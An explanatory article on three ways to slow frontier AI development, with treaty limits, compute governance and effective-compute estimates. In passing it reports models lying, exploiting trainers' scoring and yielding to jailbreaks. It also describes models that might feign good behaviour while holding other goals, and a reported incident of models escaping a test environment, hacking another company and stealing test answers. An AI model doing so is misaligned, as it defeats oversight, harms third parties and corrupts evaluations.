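# Full halts, speed limits and threshold pauses: three ways to slow frontier AI

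## What it means to slow frontier AI

Slowing frontier AI means delaying, by law or agreement, the arrival of AI models more capable than today's best. A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the highest any developer has reached. A few companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Proposals to slow frontier AI take three forms. A full halt stops the advance of capability until further notice, a speed limit caps how fast capability may rise, and a threshold pause stops developers only when a model reaches a set level of danger.

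People usually support these approaches because they believe AI is becoming capable faster than researchers are learning to make it safe. Some also want time to prepare for job losses or to keep powerful models away from criminals.

### What makes models more capable

Compute is the easiest input to see and count. It consists of the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train, study and run models. Developers measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips carry out. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the total number of operations as a key determinant of what a model can do. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

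Algorithmic progress means better methods that yield more capability from the same compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given capability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁴ operations now would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years. Progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate the paper cites, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A cap on compute alone therefore does not stop capability from rising.

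AI models now do part of the research that produces their successors. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). How much this speeds up the work is uncertain. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated in summer 2026 that AI was making software engineers at leading companies about twice as fast. Anthropic's staff put the figure at around four times in an April survey. A study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Coding is only one part of research, so none of these figures measures how much faster AI progress is as a whole.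 But the speedup can compound, since each better model helps to build the next one sooner.

### Why alignment research is short of time

Alignment research tries to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend, and to find out whether they do. An automatic training process, rather than a programmer, sets the hundreds of billions or even trillions of numerical weights that produce a model's behaviour. Researchers can link some patterns in those weights to particular inputs and outputs, but they cannot say with any certainty why a model made a choice or how it will act in situations unlike its training. Models also lie to users, exploit flaws in how trainers score them, and give way to prompts designed to get round their safeguards. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that if developers cannot fix these fairly easy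 problems, they are unlikely to solve the harder ones before superintelligence arrives. They acknowledge that they do not defend this inference in full.

Nora Belrose, by contrast, argued in a 2023 online debate about pausing AI (summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*) that alignment seemed to be going fairly well, because developers had succeeded in training language models to refuse offensive requests. Opponents answered that a model might behave well towards the people who have power over it while holding other goals, in which case its good behaviour proves little. David Manheim, another participant, thought afterwards that most of the disagreement about pausing came from such predictions and very little from values.

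Many researchers inside the companies see the shortage as urgent because of the pace of new models. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that, at the current pace, models that significantly raise the consequences of misuse and misalignment would arrive every couple of weeks, and he worried that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) collected this and similar statements in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

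Extra months help only if people use them, so we should distinguish calendar time from safety effort, the amount of relevant alignment and safety research that people and AI systems do. Several participants in the 2023 debate argued that alignment researchers learn more when they have advanced models to experiment on. If so, a year's delay with weak models may help less than a few months' delay with strong ones.

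### The three designs

A full halt bans any advance in frontier capability. It either has no end date or lasts until someone has shown that it is safe to go on. Scher and colleagues propose a halt in which the United States and China would lead a coalition that caps the size of training runs and bans research towards more capable general AI, while people go on using current models. The halt might last for decades. The researchers want it to begin early because nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous capabilities.

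A speed limit lets capability rise but caps the rate. The cap may apply to capability directly. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China set a common ceiling and raise it in step, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, told Axios in *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. A cap may also apply to an input. In the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, one option would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for openly published safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. If the government raised the customers' share to 100%, the speed limit would amount to a pause, so the two designs differ partly in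 degree.

A threshold pause lets developers keep working until a test or risk assessment shows that a model has reached a set danger level without adequate safeguards. Some companies have written such rules for themselves. OpenAI, for instance, has pledged to pause development at the risk level it calls "critical" until it can build better controls. The pause would come just before dangerous AI, when it may do the most good because researchers have the most advanced models to study. But it is hard to know when a model has reached the threshold. After OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, several outside experts thought that OpenAI might already have crossed its own threshold, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had.

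### Four choices that every design must make

A plan to slow frontier AI can restrict the size of training runs, the share of compute that goes into research, the measured capability of models, the use of AI in AI research, or the work of human researchers. Auditors can check how a company uses its compute, but that does not measure danger. A risk assessment comes closer to what people care about, but it depends on the assessor's judgement, which companies can try to sway and governments can abuse. The AI Futures Project thinks a limit on assessed risk is the best regime if governments run it well, but would start with simpler rules because a risk limit takes more preparation.

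The plan also needs a starting point. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, because once one exists, governments would have to control its use as well as further training. But starting early means society goes without useful AI for longer, and a country that slows alone may use up its lead over its rivals before the most dangerous period begins. Waiting for a milestone is also risky, because governments may change their minds, or developers may pass a more dangerous milestone before everyone accepts that they have reached the agreed one.

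A fixed end date is simple, but it may arrive before researchers have solved anything, and developers may then advance quickly by using compute or methods that built up during the wait. If the restriction instead lasts until there is evidence of safety, it may never end. Matthew Barnett raised this worry in the 2023 debate, citing the ban on above-ground nuclear tests as one example of a supposedly temporary measure that became permanent.

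The enforcer may be a company keeping its own promise, a group of companies, one government or several. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already impose a basic pause on American companies with essentially no further preparation, but that pause could not bind Chinese companies. An agreement between countries would cover more developers, but their governments would have to accept it, and each would want proof that the others were not cheating. Any enforcer also needs auditors, and their access to a company's internal information limits which rules they can check.

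The table shows the usual answers for each design. Individual plans vary, and some mix the columns.

| Choice | Full halt | Speed limit | Threshold pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule restricts | Large training runs and research that advances frontier capability | The rate at which capability, or compute for improving it, may grow | Further development once a model reaches the danger level |
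| What starts the restriction | A law or treaty taking effect | A set date or capability milestone | A test result or risk assessment |
| What ends it | Proof of safety, or nothing fixed in advance | Regulators loosen or lift the cap | Adequate safeguards for that level |
| Who enforces it | Several governments together | One government or several, with auditors | Often the company itself; a regulator could |

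### From the 2023 pause letter to "Pacing the Frontier"

The first widely known request to slow down was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023). The letter, which lists more than 31,000 signatures, called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include all key actors. If the labs did not agree quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols that outsiders would audit. The letter also quotes an earlier OpenAI statement that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of compute for new models, which would be a rough form of speed limit.

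The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explains that the signatories did not ask for a halt to AI research in general or to the use of existing systems. The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4", but the institute later suggested that a limit on training compute could serve as a proxy. The institute also admitted that the governance work it wanted would take longer than six months.

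The labs did not pause. In the debate later that year, the organisers could not find anyone to argue for the six-month version, although many participants had signed the letter. One objection was that companies would spend more than six months preparing their next large training run anyway. Participants instead defended a "surgical" pause just before dangerous AI (close to today's threshold pause), a pause until a regulator was ready to vet new models, a total stop (close to a full halt), or no pause. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement in favour of a halt. It called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely, and it has drawn more than 134,000 signatures.

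Leaders of the AI companies had mostly stayed away from such appeals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not sign in 2023. He later said the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about these risks, The Indian Express reported. Industry attitudes changed in the summer of 2026. On June 4 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into the AI company Hugging Face, where they stole the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training.

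"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees of the leading AI companies, appeared a week later, on July 28. It had 1,134 signatures that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,300 by August 4, when the US congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed it (Gottheimer, 2026, *STATEMENT*). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it as companies. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They argued that society may need more time, that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing alone, and that the tools for slowing together do not exist.

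The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They also did not say what a slowdown should restrict, what should trigger it, how long it should last or who should enforce it, so the letter is compatible with all three designs. This helped bring together people who disagree. Carroll wrote that an indefinite ban might become urgent, while another OpenAI signatory opposed stopping altogether. Only a minority of staff signed, about 10% at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory, according to a count that thezvi reproduced, which used employee numbers from LinkedIn.

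Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute welcomed the admission that society may need time but thought the letter far too soft. Soares argued that its wording makes the danger sound like one that ordinary security measures and oversight could handle, when neither would contain a self-improving superintelligence. Mowshowitz accepted part of this criticism but defended the vagueness as necessary to get so many signatures.

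### The takeoff period

Shortly after the letter appeared, the AI Futures Project proposed defining pacing as controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of capability. Its plans rely on two milestones. The Automated Coder is AI that fully automates software engineering; a company has reached this milestone when it would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The time between the two milestones is the takeoff period.

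Fully automating coding would automate only part of AI research. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a computer model of AI progress, researchers with an Automated Coder can implement experiments faster, but they still need compute to run them and good judgement, which the group calls research taste, to choose and interpret them. Once AI matches the best human researchers at research taste, people are no longer necessary for the work. Progress may then speed up sharply if AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. In some simulations, AI goes from automating all AI research to superintelligence within months, while in others the acceleration fades until developers add more compute.

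In an August 2026 example, the group assumed a takeoff period of 1.5 years at full speed. At the time, its members' median estimates for the arrival of the Automated Coder ranged from 2027 to 2030. These figures are loose because data support only some of the model's inputs, the rest are intuitive guesses, and the group itself describes the step from skill at AI research to general ability as very rough. The forecasts also assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out any deliberate slowdown.

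The members agree that aggressive pacing should begin by roughly the Automated Coder, but disagree about whether to start now. They think an earlier start would mostly add time before the Automated Coder and lengthen the takeoff period less, which could be better or worse depending on which capability levels carry most of the risk.

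## Stopping frontier development altogether

The most detailed plan for a full halt is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. It has fifteen articles, each with a commentary and examples from earlier treaties. The researchers describe its numbers as best guesses and accept that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it. They offer it as an end point that countries could approach in stages, beginning with joint declarations and information sharing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explains the motive in its *Summary* (2026) of the plan, which argues that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods.

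Each country would promise not to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell how close a given model is to that point, so countries would also promise to prevent any work that materially advances towards it. The United States and China would sit on an Executive Council that decides by consensus and may admit other countries. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. Its director could change a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

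### The limits on training

The treaty limits the number of operations in a training run. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a new model can do before training it, so they use compute as a proxy. The last column of the table shows how long each run would take on sixteen H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, at half their peak speed.

| Size of training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
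|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned | More than two years |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model | Banned | More than ten weeks |

A developer who wants to train a model in the middle band must first show inspectors all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve the run in writing. They also check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list, since an unfamiliar method would suggest forbidden research. If the model starts to show worrying abilities, the technical body can stop the run.

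The upper limit is slightly below the frontier of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of that period, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and between 50 and 100 models were over the limit by the middle of that year. Developers had published the weights of many of these models, so governments could not prevent people from running them. Governments could still prevent anyone from improving them much, which is the purpose of the separate limit on further training.

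### Finding and gathering the chips

Governments can enforce these limits only if they know where the chips are. Under the treaty, any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025) must be kept in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Scher and colleagues chose this size partly because a cluster below it would need two years to reach the banned level. A lower threshold would be safer, but small clusters are harder to find, and the rules would cover more private owners.

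Under their timetable, inspectors would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, because intelligence agencies can probably locate these already. They would reach clusters of more than 1,000 by day 10 and more than 100 by day 100. The smallest clusters would take up to two years, which conflicts with the treaty's own deadline of 120 days for countries to find and gather every cluster above the threshold. Smuggling makes the task harder, and the researchers think that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have probably entered China illegally.

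Owners would keep their chips, though those with smaller clusters might have to move them into a monitored facility and use them remotely. Large data centres could stay where they are. Factories could go on making AI chips if inspectors could track each one from production to installation, and nobody could sell chips to countries outside the treaty without special permission. The council could also cap yearly production so that no country builds up enough chips to leave the treaty and race ahead.

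Inspectors would then have to distinguish running a finished model, known as inference, from training a new one. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slower network cables could make large-scale training impractical. If inspectors could not verify what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off.

### Why a limit on compute leaks

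A fixed limit on compute becomes weaker as researchers find better methods. If methods improve threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a result that now takes sixteen H100s two years would take the same chips nine days after four years of progress. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters, and eventually for home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

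The true rate may be much higher. In December 2025, MIRI's governance team published an analysis suggesting that the compute needed to match an existing capability might fall sixtyfold a year. After one year at that rate, sixteen H100s could produce the same result in only twelve days. Both rates assume that researchers are free to look for better methods, so they indicate what would happen if governments limited only compute.

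Averages also hide sudden jumps, such as the transformer, that would give inspectors little warning. And researchers might find an approach to AI that needs far less compute than today's, in which case the limit would hardly matter.

Much of the research that produces better methods would fall below the limits. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. Researchers had developed about half of these on fewer than eight H100s, using around 10²¹ operations. Eight H100s is half the size of the smallest cluster the treaty covers, and 10²¹ operations is a tenth of the smallest training run it monitors. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world.

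The limits on compute would still hinder some of this work. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers need large runs to learn which ones to keep. The benefit of some of the most important innovations also changes with scale. A hidden group with eight chips could therefore produce promising ideas but would struggle to find out which of them advance the frontier.

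### The restrictions on research

For these reasons the treaty also restricts research. The restrictions cover better ways of training general-purpose AI and methods for spreading a training run over many small sites. They also cover advances in making AI chips and designs for more efficient ones, because a data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide. The technical body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must ban. Governments would have to stop people from carrying out, funding, teaching or publishing banned research.

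Each country would set its own penalties, which Scher thinks could plausibly include prison. Scher expects that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative. It depends on how credible the enforcement is, and the reduction may matter less if AI models do the research, because a model is easy to copy and easier to hide than a team of scientists. But governments could monitor AI models closely with fewer legal and moral objections than if they monitored people.

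Scher leaves open which research governments should ban. In the earlier *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated the technology for defining and prohibiting dangerous algorithmic research as only moderately ready. The research ban, which is meant to keep better algorithms from undermining the compute limit, is therefore one of the least finished parts of the treaty.

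### What stays legal

People could keep using existing models, including chatbots such as ChatGPT, and companies could keep selling access to them. Anyone could train small models without permission. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or robots for a specific task, would also stay legal. The technical body could permit training runs above 10²⁴ operations for purposes it considers safe, including medical technology, self-driving cars and safety evaluations.

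Existing models might still become somewhat more capable, because the definition of training methods leaves out techniques that do not change a model's weights, such as better prompts. Scher and colleagues accept that a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better on an important test, and want the technical body to watch for this.

### The case for stopping early

Since no one knows at what point AI becomes dangerous, Scher and colleagues want governments to set the limits conservatively. Limits that are too low would deprive the world of some useful AI for a time, whereas with limits that are too high, someone may build an AI that permanently takes control from humanity. Many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, and the researchers note that governments already impose strict rules in fields such as nuclear power for risks hundreds of times less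 likely.

They also want to stop before AI can automate AI research, because a model that could do so might find more efficient training methods and cancel out the limits on chips.

This argument supports leaving a margin below the dangerous level, but it does not show how wide the margin should be. When the researchers proposed the 10²⁴ limit, people were already using dozens of models above it without a catastrophe. The researchers answer that the limit must also allow for better methods, both before the treaty takes effect and afterwards, since some progress may continue despite the ban.

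In August 2025, Scher and colleagues could still say that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, and Scher expects AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any such treaty takes effect. *The Closing Window* (2026), which uses the same treaty as its model, describes what governments would have to add once catastrophically dangerous models exist. They would have to detect forbidden uses or verify that chips run only approved models, and also gather and monitor even small clusters capable of running the dangerous ones. This progress strengthens the case for stopping soon, but it also means the 2025 treaty may no longer be enough. Scher and colleagues claimed only that it would work if governments adopted it at once, and warned that further progress could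 weaken it.

### Lighter and simpler halts

The AI Futures Project proposes a much lighter halt as the first of its four options for the United States. The government would order frontier companies to use their compute only to serve outside customers and to leave the rest idle. Frontier training would stop, including training models for internal use, but companies would keep earning money from existing products. Auditors would only have to check that the work was really for outside customers, so the government would not have to measure capability or judge which research is dangerous.

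Some kinds of progress would continue. Companies could generate large amounts of training data and store it until training resumes. Human engineers could also keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models. Both would help companies advance quickly after the pause.

A company might also try to disguise the generation of training data as customer use. An outside firm could use the company's model to generate training data, filter it and send it back, or the company could save its customers' conversations and train on them later. To prevent this, the group would bar companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on data from their customers.

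A strict pause would leave no compute for safety research either. The group would like to exempt safety research, but expects regulators to have trouble telling it from research that makes models more capable. It therefore treats the pause as a stopgap until the government can enforce rules that let some training resume. It would skip the pause if catastrophic capabilities seem far enough away. An international pause might be harsher. Without preparation, the United States and China might each have to shut down most of their AI chips for a time, because neither could quickly verify that the other was using them only to serve customers.

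Other proposals differ mainly in what they restrict. Barnett and colleagues describe a moratorium on making new AI chips, which would work if the chips needed for dangerous AI do not yet exist. Rival countries could easily check that a factory had closed, for example by using satellite images or tracking its electricity use. In July 2025, the researchers thought that such a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without restrictions on research, if governments acted soon enough. But the treaty that the same three people helped to write later that year treats restrictions on research as necessary. The moratorium also becomes less useful as more data centres are built.

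In September 2026, US senator Bernie Sanders and congressman Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily freeze development of the most advanced models. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, executives who violate the ban on superintelligence would face up to 20 years in prison. The freeze would last until a new federal department is fully staffed and has written safety rules. The bill has little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress.

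Some campaigners want a ban on superintelligence without a freeze on other advanced AI. Andrea Miotti argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down would do nothing about the danger of extinction. Miotti's organisation, ControlAI, has given members of Congress a draft bill that would prohibit superintelligence but let other AI development continue. This would sacrifice less than a full halt, but legislators would have to decide where superintelligence begins. Scher and colleagues think nobody can do that, which is why they set their limits so low.

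### How a halt would end

The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- alignment researchers have solved relevant problems successfully for years;
- experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- governments have strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models;
- a cautious AI project under global monitoring is ready to take over development.

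World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. The researchers leave the details open.

That leaves a great deal to the Executive Council, which would meet with the other countries every three years to review the treaty. Because the council works by consensus, either the United States or China could block a proposal to relax the limits. A country could leave after giving a year's notice, but it would first have to give up its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. The researchers made leaving hard on purpose because one country's departure could restart the race. But a country that believed the danger had passed could not act on that belief by itself.

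Earlier treaties offer little guidance on when to end a halt. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that specifies conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most deal only with how a single country may leave. Finke therefore compared several ways of deciding when to raise a limit on training compute.

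A fixed term is easy to verify and has many precedents. But if companies expect governments to let the agreement lapse, they can spend the last months preparing for a rush, and all the interested parties will lobby at once. A treaty with no set condition for ending avoids this, but its restrictions may continue after researchers have solved the problem. Governments could instead ask a council of experts whether the risk has fallen far enough. The experts might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the governments, or be more cautious, and governments may refuse to hand over such a decision. The experts could also judge progress on a set list of technical problems, such as proving mathematically that an AI meets certain safety requirements. Such a list would be less open to dispute, but solving the problems on it might not make AI safe.

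Finke describes a general conflict between accuracy and ease of verification. The conditions that would best show whether AI has become safe are the hardest for everyone to agree on, and companies with billions at stake would try to meet the wording of those conditions but not their intent. The Sanders–Casar bill is at the other extreme, because anyone can check whether a department has its staff and rules, but having both wouldn't show that a more capable model would be safe.

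Finke recommends a compromise in which the restrictions would last for a fixed period. At the start of that period, governments would set up a new organisation to work out the conditions for relaxing them. This postpones the hardest decision but makes a specific body responsible for it. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave after four months' notice, whereas Scher and colleagues require twelve. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so countries in the agreement could respond if an outsider began to build one.

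Scher and colleagues argue against setting an end date now because it is uncertain how hard alignment is. They accept that a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but it might also be too short, and leaders could still shorten a longer halt if they later thought that acceptable. They also expect society to need at least several years to deal with problems such as mass unemployment, even if researchers solved alignment quickly. However, the treaty does not require anyone to lift the restrictions once the conditions are met, so these arguments do not resolve the worry from the 2023 debate that a temporary ban would become permanent.

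### The benefits people would give up

A long halt would delay any benefits of more capable AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) lists possible breakthroughs in science, medicine and economic productivity among the benefits of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up useful capabilities, be costly for industry and financial markets, and end the American lead in AI.

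They reply that people would keep most of what they already have. Casar made the same point about the Senate and House bill: "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT." Barnett and colleagues add that society could still gain many of the advantages of narrow AI, systems built for one kind of task. This addresses the fear that governments would take existing tools away, but it is a weaker reply to concerns about future benefits. If the next large advances in medicine or science would come from more capable general models, narrow systems may not be able to replace those models, and each year of delay would harm the people those advances would have helped.

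Whether a halt is worth delaying AI's benefits depends on how likely a catastrophe is without one. If the risk is 10%, the figure Scher and colleagues cite, and a halt would remove most of it, even large benefits might be worth postponing. A government that considers the risk far smaller could accept all their technical arguments and still refuse to sign. The public may be closer to Scher and colleagues' view. In a Future of Life Institute poll, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

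### Reach into research and publishing

The treaty would make it illegal to publish or teach some ideas in computer science. Governments would also interview researchers who had worked in the restricted areas, track where they work, and place auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, but around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and many of them work close enough to the restricted areas that they would need to know what the treaty prohibits.

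The researchers agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they defend it as a practical necessity. If methods kept improving, they argue, governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which would be a greater intrusion. They also cite precedents, including the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person works for a private company. This precedent is legally uncertain, because when the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb in 1979, it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violates freedom of speech. AI research is also much more widespread than nuclear weapons research was in 1946, and people use many of the same methods for harmless purposes.

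Another objection is that governments could abuse these powers to control their citizens. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but think the alternative is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they argue, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. They suggest keeping the powers narrow, exercising them jointly with other countries, and making their use transparent. Their comparison is convincing only if superintelligence would probably arrive soon without a halt. If it is decades away, governments would gain the powers long before anyone faced the danger that justifies them.

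## Limiting how fast capability or compute may grow

Regulators cannot measure a model's capability directly, so most proposals for a speed limit restrict something that affects it, such as the size of training runs, the share of a company's chips used for research, the age of the AI models that help with research, or the time between releases. Other proposals limit a model's score on a test. Each of these limits leaves companies some way to advance faster than the regulator intended.

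### A cap on the growth of training compute

Instead of fixing the treaty's limit on the size of training runs, governments could raise it each year, for example by doubling it. Inspectors would need much the same evidence as under a halt. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that the training compute of frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year over the past decade, so a limit that doubled each year would constrain developers immediately.

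A moving limit is also easier to administer than a fixed one. Two public models had used more than 10²⁶ operations by April 2025, and Kumar and Manning forecast that between 45 and 148 will have done so by the end of 2028. With a fixed limit, regulators would have more models to check every year. If they checked only models within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, they would have a steady 14 to 16 new ones a year. But as the limit rises, they would stop checking models of older sizes, even though those models are no less dangerous than before.

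A company could obey this cap and use its spare chips for something else. Kumar and Manning assume that only 40% of AI compute went into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and that the share falls to 30% in the following two years. The rest goes to serving customers, running experiments and generating data. A company barred from training a larger model could run more experiments to look for a better way to train one of the permitted size.

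### Why a compute cap is not a capability cap

Researchers combine compute and algorithmic progress in a quantity called effective compute, the amount of compute that would give the same result with older methods. Its growth is a product:

effective growth = growth in compute × growth in algorithmic efficiency

Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the middle of Kumar and Manning's range, and better methods multiply its effect by three each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use. Effective compute then grows 13.5-fold a year. If governments limit training compute to doubling each year, effective compute still grows sixfold, and if they freeze training compute, it still grows threefold. The last column of the table uses the much higher estimate from MIRI's governance team, a sixtyfold gain from better methods each year.

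| Growth in training compute | Time for a tenfold gain in effective compute, methods improving 3× a year | The same, methods improving 60× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5× a year (no cap) | 11 months | 5 months |
| 2× a year | 15 months | 6 months |
| None | 25 months | 7 months |

With the lower estimate, a complete freeze makes each tenfold gain take a little over twice as long. With the higher one, it adds less than two months. The higher figure may exaggerate the problem, because it measures how efficiently developers can match a capability that someone has already reached, which is easier than reaching a new one. The calculation also treats the two growth rates as independent. If the cap covers experiments too, methods will probably improve more slowly, and the cap will slow progress more than the table shows. If it covers only training runs, companies may move chips into research and improve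 their methods faster.

Recent models show how far capability can rise without larger training runs. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. A freeze on training runs at the largest size of April 2025 would therefore not have stopped most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

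In a volunteer contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a very small language model to a fixed standard on fixed hardware. This isolates the effect of better methods, though only at that small scale. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024, a 33-fold gain in 82 steps.

Growth rates can also change abruptly. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next fragment of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis (Cotra and Denain, 2026), fits two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156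 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times faster.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes most of this acceleration to long-term investments in research and compute, and a smaller part to automation. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) similarly suggests that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years, then solved it and applied the accumulated research and spare compute all at once. If so, part of the acceleration came from a backlog that OpenAI can use only once. Still, a regulator who had based a cap on the 2022 to 2025 trend would have badly misjudged the pace of progress in 2026.

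A sevenfold change in loss does not mean capability is growing seven times faster. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pretraining loss, though they were released almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages of training, which pretraining loss does not measure.

### Minimum shares of compute

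The AI Futures Project proposes that a company use at least 70% of its compute for customers and at least 25% for published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for improving models. These minimums cover all the company's chips, so moving chips from training to experiments would not let it exceed that 5%.

Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models how such a rule affects speed in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The simple model assumes that a company normally uses half its compute for capability research, and that it needs four times the compute to do this research twice as fast. Cutting the share from 50% to 5% then makes the research about three times slower. The AI Futures Project expects some of the safety research to improve capability too, by about as much as another 5% of compute would. Including this effect, capability research is only about 2.2 times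 slower.

But a fixed share of a company's compute grows as its total compute grows. In Gan's scenario, the total doubles every six months. After about 20 months, 5% of it equals 50% of the starting amount, so the company is again using as much compute for capability research as it did before the rule. Its progress is still slower than it would have been with no rule, but regulators who want to hold it at the reduced speed must keep lowering the share or also cap the total. Gan notes that a company could even build more data centres to regain its speed. These numbers are illustrative, since Gan takes most of them from the AI Futures Project's judgments.

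The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough to verify the customers' share if the government threatens harsh enough penalties. It would prefer auditors who have as much access as a trusted employee.

Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the group proposes making companies publish all work done with the safety share of their compute. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with all its competitors. Auditors could check that everything is public without judging what kind of research it is.

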